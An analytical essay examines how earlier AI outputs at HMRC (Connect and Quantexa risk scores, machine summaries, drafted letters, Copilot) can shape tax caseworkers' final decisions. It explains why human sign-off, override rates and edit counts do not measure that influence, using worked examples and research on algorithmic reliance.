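# Human Final Decisions in Tax Enquiries and the Influence of Earlier AI Outputs

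## How a tax enquiry runs and where software enters it

A tax enquiry is a tax authority's formal check of a return or claim. In the United Kingdom, the authority is HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). Under self-assessment, a person or company works out the tax due and files a return, and the figures stand unless an HMRC officer, also called a "caseworker", looks into them. HMRC carried out 306,000 compliance checks, a wider category that includes formal enquiries, in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

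Officers open and close tax enquiries. The final decision, such as a closure notice, an assessment or a penalty, fixes the taxpayer's position. Tax authorities that use software in this work generally say that a human officer still makes that decision, but software may already have produced three kinds of upstream outputs about the case. A risk indicator is a score or flag indicating that a return may be wrong, and it affects whether anyone looks at the return. A machine summary is a language model's shortened account of the taxpayer's documents, so it affects what the officer knows. A suggested response is a letter, question or conclusion that software drafts for the officer to edit or send.

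HMRC publishes the internal manuals its officers work from, with some passages withheld, and labels the pages with codes (EM is the Enquiry Manual). The manuals are a good record of what officers are supposed to do at each stage, but a much weaker record of what they do in practice.

### From the return to the choice of case

HMRC processes many claims before checking them. In *The Tax Administration Framework Review* (2024), HMRC's summary of replies to a call for evidence, several respondents complained that a claimant who receives a repayment may think HMRC has approved it, and may have spent the money by the time an enquiry begins.

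HMRC can correct some errors without opening an enquiry. Under its *EM1502*, an officer has nine months from receiving a return to correct an obvious mistake, where there can be no doubt about the right entry. The officer can also correct anything else that HMRC has reason to think is wrong from information it already holds. The taxpayer cannot appeal against the correction but can reject it. Software could make the arithmetical corrections without much controversy. In *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, a discussion paper for the Institute for Fiscal Studies' Tax Law Review Committee, Nathwani (2024) classes tracking late returns and fixing arithmetic as mechanical, but says that opening an enquiry, stating a conclusion in a closure notice and making a late assessment all require an officer's judgement.

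Risk assessment comes next, and software can cover far more returns than any officer could. For trusts and estates, HMRC's *TSEM2105* sets out three steps: the system applies risk factors to every return it captures, a risk team picks out cases that might suit an enquiry, and a compliance manager selects from those. So people make two of the three choices, presumably starting from the returns the system has marked.

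Inheritance tax enquiries follow much the same process, but with people doing the software's work. Under HMRC's *IHTM29031*, risk assessors refer the riskiest accounts to the compliance team with a summary of the risks, and an investigator then reassesses the case to decide which aspects deserve an enquiry. Flags and summaries are therefore older than the tools that now generate them. The reassessment matters because it can give the investigator a reason to disagree with the risk assessor.

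According to HMRC's *CH206200*, most checks in its main compliance group start from a risk that has already been identified. A very small proportion of enquiries are random. HMRC's *EM0093* gives the reasons for these, including estimating how much tax goes unpaid, improving risk assessment and making sure that checks also reach returns nobody thought risky. An officer working a random case has no risk indicator to start from.

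### Connect

HMRC's best-known source of risk indicators is Connect, a data-matching system it developed in 2010 with help from BAE Systems, a defence and technology company. Connect links records from different sources that seem to concern the same person, business or address, so that staff can compare them with what the taxpayer declared.

The standard example is card payment data, which HMRC obtains from merchant acquirers, the firms that process card payments for shops. HMRC uses it to look for "ghosts", who pay no tax at all, and "moonlighters", who declare only some of their income. According to Civil Service Quarterly's *Fighting crime with better data* (2015), analysts once needed weeks to piece such connections together. HMRC also matches large sets of addresses to find places where there may be undeclared trading. A bad match could put one household's trade on another household's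 record. The European Labour Authority's *Data mining tools and methods to tackle the hidden economy* (2021) notes that this largely automatic process still needs human decisions to deal with its pitfalls.

Some of Connect's other data sources are disputed. Nathwani repeats press reports that it holds 55 billion items of data, including browsing records, emails and social media, but says that nobody has verified them. GHLD's *Connect boosts HMRC compliance yield* (2025), an accountancy firm's article, reports that HMRC says the system does not examine emails or browser histories, or monitor social media. It is much more certain that Connect uses tax returns, card-processing data and information from overseas tax authorities.

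HMRC uses Connect heavily. Connect cases brought in about £4.6 billion in 2024–25, compared with a yearly average of £3.4 billion, according to *HMRC finds value in ‘big data’ after bringing in extra £4.6billion*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons on HMRC's reply to a freedom of information request. GHLD reports that Connect enabled 540,000 compliance cases that year. HMRC counted about 316,000 compliance checks in the same year, so the two figures must measure different things, and neither gives the number of enquiries that began with a Connect flag.

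HMRC says little about what information officers receive. It has withheld its description of Connect from a manual for staff who check labour providers, but HMRC's *Systems and processes* still contains the procedure for requesting an "ICE report". ICE stands for "integrated compliance environment", which the accountancy firm Azets gives as another name for Connect in *£4.6bn recovered by HMRC through data analytics tool 'Connect'*. The caseworker fills in a form with the reason for the search and any known addresses, dates of birth or associates. A colleague with a licence runs the search and puts the results in the case folder as a spreadsheet, and the caseworker then has 30 days to send feedback. HMRC recommends that the two discuss the search, perhaps sitting together, to limit irrelevant data in the report.

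If that procedure is typical (the page covers only one part of compliance work), the caseworker receives a selection of records shaped by a colleague's choice of search terms. The selection comes without a conclusion, so the caseworker still has to work out what the records mean.

### Rules, predictive models and language models

People call all sorts of software "AI", and the differences matter for how an officer could check it.

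A programmer writes a fixed rule as a condition and a result. For example, a return filed after the deadline incurs a £100 penalty, and anyone who knows the filing date and the rule can check the outcome.

A predictive model works from past cases. According to the European Labour Authority, HMRC's models for value added tax (VAT) use returns, debts, traders' characteristics and the results of earlier audit visits, and analysts use the models to pick out the riskiest traders. Most are econometric models, which are statistical formulas that weigh several factors at once. A high score means that the trader resembles others whose returns turned out to be wrong. It does not establish that this trader's return is wrong or identify which legal condition the trader might have failed.

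Some predictive models are also hard to explain. Nathwani argues that an officer who gives reasons for the output of a "black box" model is reverse-engineering it, and so is guessing why the model produced that result. This objection is strong against complex machine learning but weaker against a formula whose weights an analyst can read.

A language model responds to text with text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It can shorten a forty-page file or draft a letter about it. HMRC has begun to adopt one such tool, Microsoft's Copilot, to summarise case information. A summary can leave out a crucial paragraph and still read smoothly, so an officer will find the gap only by going back to the document.

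### The enquiry itself

To open an enquiry into a company's return, an officer must give the company written notice before a legal deadline. The enquiry can usually cover anything in the return. HMRC's *COM71010* states that the corporation tax computer system does not issue the notice, so someone in the local office has to send a letter. HMRC's *EM1551* requires officers to use standard opening letters, so ready-made wording was part of the job long before language models. Unlike a standard letter, which is the same for everyone, a language model's draft concerns one taxpayer and may contain a false statement of fact about them.

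The opening letter is deliberately neutral. As HMRC's *EM1560* instructs, the officer asks for information without challenging the return, even when HMRC already holds evidence of missing income. The officer does not tell the taxpayer if the enquiry is random. HMRC's instructions differ slightly on what else to reveal. HMRC tells officers in COM71010 not to give reasons for being dissatisfied with a return, but in *EM1805* it tells them to explain the risks they have identified wherever possible. Neither instruction requires an officer to mention that the risk came from software.

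Next the officer decides what to ask for and weighs the reply. Software can suggest questions, search the documents that come back and summarise them. Several officers may share this work, but under HMRC's *Opening the Enquiry* one of them is the case owner, who keeps oversight and issues the opening and closing notices. When signing, the case owner may therefore already be relying on a colleague's reading of part of the evidence. This differs from relying on software because the case owner can ask the colleague what was in an appendix and why it seemed unimportant.

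An officer ends a company enquiry by sending the company a final closure notice. HMRC's *EM3833* requires the notice to state that the enquiry is complete, give the officer's conclusions, and make any amendments to the return that those conclusions require. The company then has 30 days to appeal against the amendment. A 2014 HMRC consultation explains that once HMRC has closed an enquiry, or missed the time limit for opening one, it can challenge the return only if it makes a "discovery" of a possible loss of tax. The officer then issues an assessment.

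Caseworkers make most of these decisions under a manager's oversight. Outside the largest businesses, a dispute has to go to a dispute resolution board only when more than £5 million of tax is at risk, so ordinary small-company cases do not reach one. HMRC also checks a sample of settled cases. In 2025–26 a specialist team reviewed 400 and found that the taxpayer had paid too much in 15 of them.

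A taxpayer who disagrees can ask for a statutory review, in which an HMRC officer who had no part in the original decision checks it against the law and HMRC's guidance. Excluding automatic penalties, HMRC dealt with 5,755 reviews in 2025–26 and changed or cancelled about a third of the decisions. The taxpayer can also appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of HMRC. It decided 2,910 tax appeals that year, 245 of them for the taxpayer. These figures cover only people who objected and pursued the dispute, and they do not show which cases involved earlier AI outputs. Software can supply material at this stage too. If the reviewer starts from the same machine summary as the first officer, they start with the same gaps in their information, unless the taxpayer points them out.

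### An invented case

The following case is invented, though each step fits the procedure above.

A small software company claims £60,000 of research and development (R&D) tax relief, on which the government spent £8.0 billion in 2025–26. To qualify, the company's project must have tried to resolve a technological uncertainty, which is roughly a problem that a competent professional in the field could not readily solve. HMRC processes the return and pays the company.

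Some months later a predictive model flags the claim because it resembles earlier claims that officers later reduced. An officer takes up the case, sends the standard opening letter and asks for a description of the project. The company replies with a fourteen-page technical report. On page eleven its engineers explain that they did not know whether two databases could stay consistent when the connection between them failed under heavy load, and that the published methods they tried had not worked.

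A language model summarises the report in half a page. The summary accurately covers the product, the staff costs and the dates, but omits the passage on page eleven. A drafting tool turns the summary into a letter saying that HMRC is refusing the relief because the company described no technological uncertainty. The officer compares the letter with the summary and finds that they agree, which is unsurprising because the tool wrote the letter from the summary. The officer corrects a date, signs the letter, and issues a closure notice that removes the £60,000.

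In the notice, the officer states that the enquiry is complete, gives a conclusion and amends the return, as HMRC requires. An officer who had read all fourteen pages, found the engineers' account unconvincing and refused the claim could have issued a notice with the same amendment and signature. The human signature therefore doesn't show how much the flag, the summary and the draft influenced the decision.

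## Why the final decision does not measure influence

An upstream output's influence is the difference between what happened in a case and what would have happened without that output. Measuring it in the software company's case would require knowing what the officer would have done without the software. If the officer would have read all fourteen pages and refused the relief anyway, the summary and draft letter had no influence on the result. If the officer would have found page eleven and allowed the claim, the summary and letter cost the company £60,000. The flag may also have influenced the result, because there might have been no enquiry without it.

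*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sets this comparison out formally. D(1) is the decision a person makes after seeing an AI recommendation, and D(0) is the decision that person would make in the same case without it. The recommendation influenced the decision if the two differ. But an officer decides a case only once, so only one of the two ever happens. The closure notice, the signature on it and the log of who opened the file record only D(1), and adding the officer's grade and the time of signing to the log would not show what D(0) would have been.

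An officer asked what they would have decided without the AI output, D(0), could answer honestly and still be wrong. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence that people change how they decide in response to an algorithm without noticing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on a claim about D(0) when it upheld a criminal sentence on the ground that the lower court would have imposed the same one without considering the defendant's score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it can only accompany decisions that judges would have reached anyway.

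Earlier AI outputs can influence a decision by affecting which cases an officer sees, which facts the officer notices, and what wording and conclusion the officer starts from. An officer who rewrites an entire draft letter may still be writing about a case selected by a model, using only the facts included in a summary.

### Which cases the officer sees

Suppose a tax authority receives 50,000 returns from each of two groups, A and B, and 2,500 returns in each group are wrong. A predictive model flags 2,000 returns in Group A and 500 in Group B, and half of the flagged returns in each group are wrong. The authority opens an enquiry into every flagged return and no others. Its officers find every error in the returns they examine and never adjust a correct one.

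| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong returns | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Returns the model flags | 2,000 | 500 |
| Adjustments officers make | 1,000 | 250 |
| Blameless taxpayers who go through an enquiry | 1,000 | 250 |
| Wrong returns that nobody examines | 1,500 | 2,250 |

Group A ends up with four times as many adjustments as Group B, and four times as many blameless taxpayers go through an enquiry. The groups made the same number of mistakes and the officers treated them identically, so the gap is entirely a selection effect. The model influenced the results by determining which cases officers saw.

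The gap between the groups appears only in the full set of returns. A wrong return had a 40% chance of reaching an officer in Group A and a 10% chance in Group B. For a correct return, the chances were about 2.1% and 0.5%. Checking the officers' work would not reveal this gap, because half of the enquiries in each group end in an adjustment and every adjustment is correct.

The authority can't easily do that calculation, because it doesn't know how many of the unexamined returns are wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a similar difficulty, called the selective labels problem, in bail hearings. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. In the example, a tax authority that looked only at its closed enquiries would count 1,000 errors in Group A and 250 in Group B, and might conclude that Group A is less honest. Training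 its next model on those enquiries could widen the gap. HMRC's VAT models draw on earlier audit visits, though that doesn't show that they have this problem. Random enquiries are a partial remedy, because a large enough random sample would show that 5% of returns are wrong in both groups.

"Without the output" also needs a definite meaning here, because the authority would have chosen its cases somehow. If it had picked the same number of returns, 2,500, at random, officers would have examined about 1,250 in each group, finding only about 62 errors and putting nearly 1,190 blameless taxpayers through an enquiry in each. By that comparison, the model spared some blameless taxpayers an enquiry in Group A and far more in Group B. If the alternative was an equally accurate model that flagged 1,250 returns in each group, 625 blameless taxpayers in Group A would have faced an enquiry, and the actual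 model put another 375 through one. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a claim about influence is vague unless it specifies the alternative. Real disparities, such as those researchers have found in United States tax audits, are harder still to interpret because nobody can simply stipulate how many returns in each group are wrong.

Putting a person between the model and the officer helps only to a limited extent, because a manager who chooses only from flagged returns can remove a case from the list but can't add one that the model left out.

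### Which facts the officer notices

Once a case is open, a machine summary can influence it by leaving something out. In the software company's case, the officer never knew about the engineers' account on page eleven, so there was no disagreement to record. Counting disagreements between officers and software will miss this kind of influence.

A summary can also influence an officer who reads the whole document afterwards. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) hypothesised that a summary at the top of a page would persuade people more because of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives, and primacy, the tendency to remember best what came first. *First Impressions* (2026) reports a consistent result from an experiment with AI summaries and user reviews. The summaries moved people's ratings more when people read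 them before the reviews than after, while the reviews had the same effect in either position. Rating something one might buy is very different from weighing evidence in a tax enquiry, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a case file could easily omit the order of reading, and an officer can truthfully record having read both the company's report and the summary, whichever came first.

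A summary's emphasis can also influence the officer. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after they saw a risk score. If most of a half-page summary is about staff costs, the officer may well spend most of the enquiry on them. The officer could then reject every conclusion the software suggests and still be deciding a question that the software made prominent.

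### Which words the officer starts from

When an officer starts from an AI's suggested response, the amount that survives in the final text can support opposite conclusions about the AI's influence. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, compared an AI draft with the experts' final text. In one check, which scored how similar sentences were, most of the AI's sentences had a close counterpart in the final text, which suggests heavy reliance on the draft. However, the final text was longer, and most of its sentences had no counterpart in the draft, which suggests heavy intervention by the experts. Both descriptions are accurate, so a tax authority with similar figures could choose whichever it preferred.

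A more basic problem with counting sentences is that the sentences in a decision letter aren't equally important. The officer in the R&D case could have rewritten the whole letter in plainer English and kept the refusal. A comparison of the two versions would then show almost no shared text, even though the software's conclusion was unchanged. Another officer might change "did not describe" to "described" and reverse the outcome with hardly any editing. Even a perfect record of edits only compares the draft with the final letter, so it doesn't show what the officer would have written without the draft.

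### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of cases in which the officer departs from what the software indicated. Green found that documents defending American risk-assessment tools cite people's freedom to override the tools as a limit on the algorithm's influence. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the human involvement is nominal.

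Suppose officers make 100 yes-or-no decisions and agree with a tool in 90 of them. If they would have reached the tool's answer in 90 cases without seeing it, the tool had no net effect. If they would have reached it in only 60, the tool changed at least 30 decisions. The authority's records would show 90 agreements and 10 overrides either way.

"At least" is needed because the tool can change decisions in both directions. An officer may adopt the tool's answer in one case and reject a sound answer in another because they have grown suspicious of the tool. If officers would have agreed with the tool in 90 cases anyway, between 0 and 20 individual decisions could still have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. If they would have agreed in 60, the number is between 30 and 50.

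Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with the ambiguity by counting only the cases where the person and the AI would have given different answers. They define reliance as the probability that the person follows the AI's recommendation in those cases. Suppose that officers never abandon an answer they already share with the tool. Two groups of officers can then have the same 10% override rate but very different reliance. If the first group would have agreed with the tool unaided in 90 of 100 cases and kept their own answer in the other 10, their reliance was 0%. If the second group would have agreed in 60 and gave way in 30 of the other 40, their reliance was 75%.

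Experimenters often calculate a similar figure, the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of times people switched to the system's answer divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. An authority that records only final decisions can't calculate the fraction because it doesn't know when its officers initially disagreed.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how misleading a raw agreement rate can be. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed bail hearings in which a judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation only in cases chosen at random. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge had seen it and 69.9% of the time when the judge hadn't, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The researchers could tell influence from agreement only because they had the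 hearings without the recommendation for comparison. Even with that comparison, an average can hide changes that offset each other. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, found little overall effect, but tentative signs that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and harsher towards men whom it classed as risky.

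A low override rate can mean that the tool is good and officers independently reach the same answers, or that nobody is checking it. A high rate isn't much more reassuring. In the example with Groups A and B, the model was responsible for the entire gap between the groups, even though officers closed half of the flagged cases without an adjustment, which someone could cite as a 50% override rate and evidence of vigorous human judgement. The rate also leaves out the 97,500 returns that the model didn't flag. Officers followed the model on all of them without looking, and 3,750 were wrong.

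### Measuring how far an officer moved

Many decisions in an enquiry concern an amount, and here psychologists have a more precise measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an officer estimates that a trader left £10,000 of income off a return. The officer then sees a tool's suggested figure of £20,000 and settles on £16,000. The officer moved £6,000 of the £10,000 between the two figures, so the weight of advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means that the officer kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that the officer adopted the tool's figure.

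*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from experiments of this kind. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. If officers behave similarly, what managers tell them about a tool could affect how closely they follow it, whether or not the description is accurate.

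The formula requires a judgement that the officer recorded before seeing the advice. A case file that contains only the suggested £20,000 and the final £16,000 is consistent with almost any degree of influence. The weight is 0.6 if the officer started at £10,000, 0.2 if the officer started at £15,000, and 0 if the officer started at £16,000. If the officer started at £18,000, the weight is −1 because the officer moved away from the advice. Asking the officer afterwards is a poor substitute, because the officer has already seen the £20,000 and may not remember the earlier view accurately.

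The officer must also form the initial judgement before seeing any of the outputs. Suppose the officer in the R&D case read the machine summary, noted that the whole £60,000 should be removed, and only then opened the draft letter, which proposed the same thing. The initial figure would equal the advice, so the formula would divide by zero and give no answer. The letter would seem to have changed nothing, but the summary may already have determined the officer's first view and, through it, the outcome.

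Even a properly measured weight of 0 doesn't rule out influence. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found that advice could make people more confident even when they didn't change their estimates, particularly when the advice was close to their own estimate. An officer who estimates £10,000 and then sees a suggestion of £10,200 may keep the original figure but stop asking for invoices. The weight of advice is 0, but the enquiry might have ended differently if the officer had kept asking for them.

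Recording an officer's first view can also change the influence being measured. Yaniv (2012) reports that people who already hold an opinion give less weight to other people's opinions than to their own. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) notes that asking people for a provisional decision first has helped to reduce their reliance on wrong AI recommendations. An authority that measures influence this way will therefore probably find less of it than exists in its ordinary cases, where officers see the software's output first. This reduction may be a good reason to adopt the practice, but it makes the resulting figure a poor estimate of the software's influence before the change.

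### What an officer's power to intervene does show

A tax authority could fairly reply that this underestimates its officers. An officer with the power to reject an output, the evidence to test it and enough time to do so can stop an error, so it surely matters that such a person made the final decision.

It does matter. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give perhaps the most careful version of this argument. They say that effective oversight requires four things:

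- causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation and about what to do;
- self-control, meaning that the person can choose a course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to do what the role requires.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. They exclude "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to affect the outcome. A button for rejecting the tool's answer would be a pseudo-option if the system ignored the officer's rejection. People seem to notice the difference. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less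 causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

When an officer meets these conditions, a human final decision shows that a person could have intervened and is answerable for the result. A taxpayer can ask that person for reasons and challenge them. Nathwani says HMRC's officers are generally the primary decision-makers under its current arrangements, even when technology helps them. Nathwani also defines automated decision-making to include any process in which technology does part of the initial work without human intervention, even if an officer reviews it later. The two positions are consistent because an officer can be fully responsible for a decision whose content came mostly from software.

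The argument fails only when someone uses it to infer that the software had little influence. The faultless officers in the example with Groups A and B had ample authority, evidence and time, and they cleared every blameless taxpayer they met, but they had no effect on the fourfold gap. The officer in the R&D case may have had the power to allow the claim, the full report and time to read it, but these were of little use because nothing in the summary gave the officer a reason to suspect an error and open page eleven.

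If officers catch every error the software makes, the outputs they accept are all correct. That is a strong reason to trust their decisions, but it doesn't show that they would have reached the same decisions without the software.

To infer low influence, an authority needs evidence about D(0). In a single case, the best evidence would be a dated note showing that the officer reached the same conclusion for the same reasons, working from the original documents before seeing any output. This would be strong evidence that the summary and the draft changed little, though it wouldn't show why the authority opened the case. To assess influence on selection, the authority needs to know what officers find in returns that the model didn't flag. To assess influence across many decisions, it needs to compare similar cases that officers decided with and without the output, ideally assigned at random.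 An authority could run such trials itself. If officers override the tool more often when it is wrong than when it is right, that would be good evidence that they are checking its output, but they might still depend on it heavily in the cases where they find nothing wrong.

High influence is acceptable when the output is right. Suppose the machine summary had pointed to a paragraph the officer would otherwise have missed, in which the company admitted buying the supposedly new software off the shelf. The officer opens the report, confirms the passage and refuses the relief. The summary has changed the outcome for the better. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls it "correct AI reliance" when someone abandons a wrong answer for correct advice, and "over-reliance" when someone abandons a right answer for wrong advice. Low influence is the problem when someone keeps a wrong answer despite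 correct advice, which the paper calls "incorrect self-reliance".

The same goes for the trader's missing income, where a weight of advice of 0.6 was too high if the true figure was £10,000 and too low if it was £20,000. An authority therefore has to measure accuracy separately from influence, and one can change without the other. In the Wisconsin trial, seeing the tool's recommendations brought the judge's decisions closer to them but left the judge's error rate unchanged.

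## What HMRC has disclosed about its use of AI

Since the start of 2025, ministers and HMRC officials have made a series of public statements about AI in tax compliance, most of them about who makes the final decision. HMRC has disclosed far less about how earlier AI outputs influence that decision, and it doesn't appear to have published any comparison of cases that officers decided with and without those outputs.

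### Ministers' answers to Parliament

In January 2025 an MP asked the Treasury what HMRC had used AI for over the previous 12 months. The minister, Murray (2025), replied in *Revenue and Customs* that HMRC used predictive analytics to identify the taxpayers most likely to be non-compliant, document analysis to find possible fraud, and other tools to predict debt. He added that "all tools maintain a 'human in the loop' to take decisions."

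A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part somewhere in a process that software otherwise runs. Murray didn't say which decisions that person makes. In the example with Groups A and B, an officer handled every enquiry, so there was a human in the loop, but nobody looked at the 97,500 returns that the model left unflagged. Murray gave the assurance only when discussing compliance. He didn't repeat it when he mentioned software that recommends the next step in recovering a debt, though he may have meant it to cover that software too.

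Ten months later, another Treasury minister was more emphatic. In *Tax Avoidance and Tax Evasion*, Tomlinson (2025) told an MP that "final decisions are always made by experienced, trained case workers", even when AI supports the decision. In the same answer, he said that HMRC was expanding its use of AI to identify cases for investigation. His firmest promise was about the final decision, and HMRC could keep it however strongly AI had influenced the earlier stages of a case.

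He also said that where AI might affect what happens to a taxpayer, HMRC ensures that the results are explainable and that a human oversees them. This commitment could matter more, and it could cover a risk indicator or a machine summary. But he didn't say who has to be able to understand the explanation, or whether an enquiry that ends without an adjustment counts as an effect on the taxpayer. HMRC's plans may also make the commitment harder to keep. Cattell (2025), in *HMRC's plans for AI*, reports that HMRC told a stakeholder conference about using deep learning to turn many parameters into a predictive score. Deep learning models pass data through many layers of calculation, so an analyst can't simply read off their weights as they can with the econometric models HMRC has used for VAT.

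Despite the word "always", Tomlinson's promise is probably best read as a description of how HMRC handles cases now. HMRC already issues some penalties automatically, and its privacy notice now covers the circumstances in which it may make automated decisions, according to a change log for HMRC's *Data Protection Act (DPA) information HM Revenue and Customs hold about you* (2024). Tax Adviser magazine reports HMRC's view that AI tools for automated decision-making are still a few years away, so HMRC evidently expects the technology to become available.

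In May 2026 an MP asked what safeguards would prevent AI from profiling people by demographic group under HMRC's contract with Quantexa, a British data analytics company. Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud*, replied that HMRC closely monitors its use of Quantexa and doesn't routinely collect demographic data or data on protected characteristics, such as race. He made no claim about human decisions this time, though a promise about the final decision wouldn't have answered a question about selection.

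Leaving out demographic data is only a partial safeguard. A model without ethnicity data can still flag one ethnic group more often if it relies on something that varies between groups, such as address or occupation. HMRC would also find it harder to detect a gap like the one between Groups A and B, because it would need to estimate which taxpayers belong to each group or get that data from elsewhere.

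### Risk scores from Quantexa

*HMRC signs £175m Quantexa deal to build “sovereign” AI and data platform* (Horton, 2026) reports that the Quantexa contract runs for ten years and is worth £175 million. Quantexa will combine HMRC's data with other sources to look for fraud and honest mistakes. It will also help HMRC trace payments that taxpayers made under the wrong reference number, which should spare some people a demand for tax they have already paid. ITPro's *This is a practical step that paves the way* adds that the work could later help HMRC speed up decisions and automate more of its error detection.

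Quantexa told the BBC that people would still check its software's findings, according to Engadget's *The UK's tax authority is turning to AI to help identify fraud*. Quantexa's chief executive, Vishal Marria, said that AI in government "cannot operate as a black box" and that decisions must be auditable and explainable. These assurances come from the company selling the system, but human checks would give real protection to people whom the software wrongly links to a fraud.

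A later contract suggests that the scores will go to caseworkers. In October 2026 the American software company Salesforce announced an agreement, worth up to £2 billion over 15 years, to run the platform HMRC uses to manage its dealings with taxpayers. Salesforce said that Quantexa's tools would give caseworkers "real-time risk scores" (Ingham, 2026, *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services*).

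Under the procedure for labour providers, a caseworker who wants data from Connect gets a spreadsheet with no conclusion. A live score would be a kind of conclusion, and the officer could still see it while reading the taxpayer's explanation. The score could then influence both whether there is an enquiry and how the officer weighs the evidence. Salesforce hasn't explained whether officers will see the reasons behind a score, or whether the score will change as they add notes to the file.

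Salesforce's AI software will triage incoming queries and send complex cases to specialists. This adds another selection effect, because an officer without specialist knowledge may decide a case that the software wrongly classed as simple. Salesforce said that trained staff would still oversee every taxpayer decision, which is a weaker promise than Tomlinson's because a person can oversee a decision without making it.

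### A summariser for R&D claims

HMRC made its most detailed disclosure about machine summaries at a meeting with R&D tax advisers and claimants on 10 March 2026. According to the *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026), HMRC was testing a tool that summarises the main content of R&D reports and of the Additional Information Form, in which companies describe their projects. The tool gives caseworkers an overview "before they dig into reviewing full details".

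HMRC wanted the summariser to make processing more efficient, speed up payment of legitimate claims, free up specialists for complex cases and create more time for meetings with companies. Only a small pilot group had access, and it used the tool only on cases where compliance work had finished. HMRC said nobody had used the tool for live casework, contact with taxpayers or decisions. HMRC was still evaluating the tests in March, and it doesn't appear to have announced a rollout by October 2026.

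Using finished cases was a sensible precaution, because a bad summary couldn't harm a taxpayer. It also meant HMRC could check the summaries against the officers' decisions. If an officer had allowed a claim because of a particular passage, for example, HMRC could check whether the summary mentioned it. But because the officers had already decided, this check wouldn't show whether reading the summary first would have changed their decisions. HMRC could test that by giving the same files to new officers, some with the summary and some without, but it hasn't said whether it did.

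Finished compliance cases are also an odd sample for a tool partly meant to speed up good claims, because most are claims that HMRC had some reason to doubt. A summariser could do well on those and still make a sound but badly written report look weak.

HMRC evidently expects officers to read the full documents after the summary. This would catch many omissions, but reading the summary first could still shape what officers look for. It is less clear how summaries would save time if they still have to read everything. Officers might read faster once they know what a report is about, or HMRC might also use the summaries to select which claims need a close reading.

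HMRC's longer-term plans go beyond summaries. Cattell reports that HMRC's Transformation Roadmap, published in July 2025, includes generative AI that could summarise case documents and answer queries for caseworkers, and an AI assistant that would provide advice and guidance specific to the case. If an officer asked the assistant whether a project met the definition of R&D, the answer would be close to a suggested conclusion, even if HMRC describes the assistant as a source of guidance.

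### Copilot

Microsoft's Copilot was live at HMRC in March 2026, though the summariser may not have been. HMRC told the same meeting that all staff who had completed its AI training, including R&D caseworkers, now had access to Copilot. Copilot can also summarise reports and draft letters, so HMRC's statement that it never used the summariser on a live case doesn't rule out that an R&D officer has read an AI-generated summary of one. Whether any officer has done so depends on what HMRC's acceptable use policy permits and whether officers follow it. HMRC said it was still rolling out full training on the policy to its specialist R&D caseworkers.

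Reports differ on how many Copilot licences HMRC has. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reports that HMRC had invested in 32,000 licences when the rollout began and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026. *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (Horton, 2026) reports that James Mitton, HMRC's head of AI, said in April 2026 that HMRC had rolled out 29,000. Most likely, HMRC had bought 32,000 licences and given out 29,000 of them. Staff must complete a 90-minute training session before they get a licence, so some delay would be normal. The figures don't show how many licence holders work on tax enquiries or what they use Copilot for.

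Mitton said he wanted staff to use AI tools with material marked "Official Sensitive", a government label for information that needs extra protection. He also said HMRC was about to switch on agents, AI programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. An officer might then find it harder to reconstruct how Copilot produced a draft, because an agent may have chosen which documents to consult before writing it.

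According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, HMRC tested Copilot on its own staff, allocating 3,000 licences at random across different roles in Phase III of the trial. After HMRC adjusted for uneven use and bias in who answered the survey, participants' reported time savings were 2–3% of the working week, or about an hour for someone working full time. Among people who didn't use Copilot, 46% mentioned worries about security and data privacy.

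Random allocation was a good choice, because people who volunteer to try a new tool may well like it more than their colleagues do. In the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation* (2025), by contrast, volunteers made up about 70% of the sample. But randomisation is of limited help when the main result is people's own estimate of the time they saved. Someone without a licence can't estimate how much time Copilot saved them, so that figure has no control group.

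Collab365 Spaces reports results only on time saved and staff opinion. It gives none on the accuracy of Copilot's summaries, how often staff checked them or whether the summaries changed a decision. The same random allocation could have helped show whether they changed decisions, if enough of the 3,000 licences went to officers working on similar enquiries. HMRC could have compared how often officers with and without Copilot amended a return, and how many of their decisions were upheld on review.

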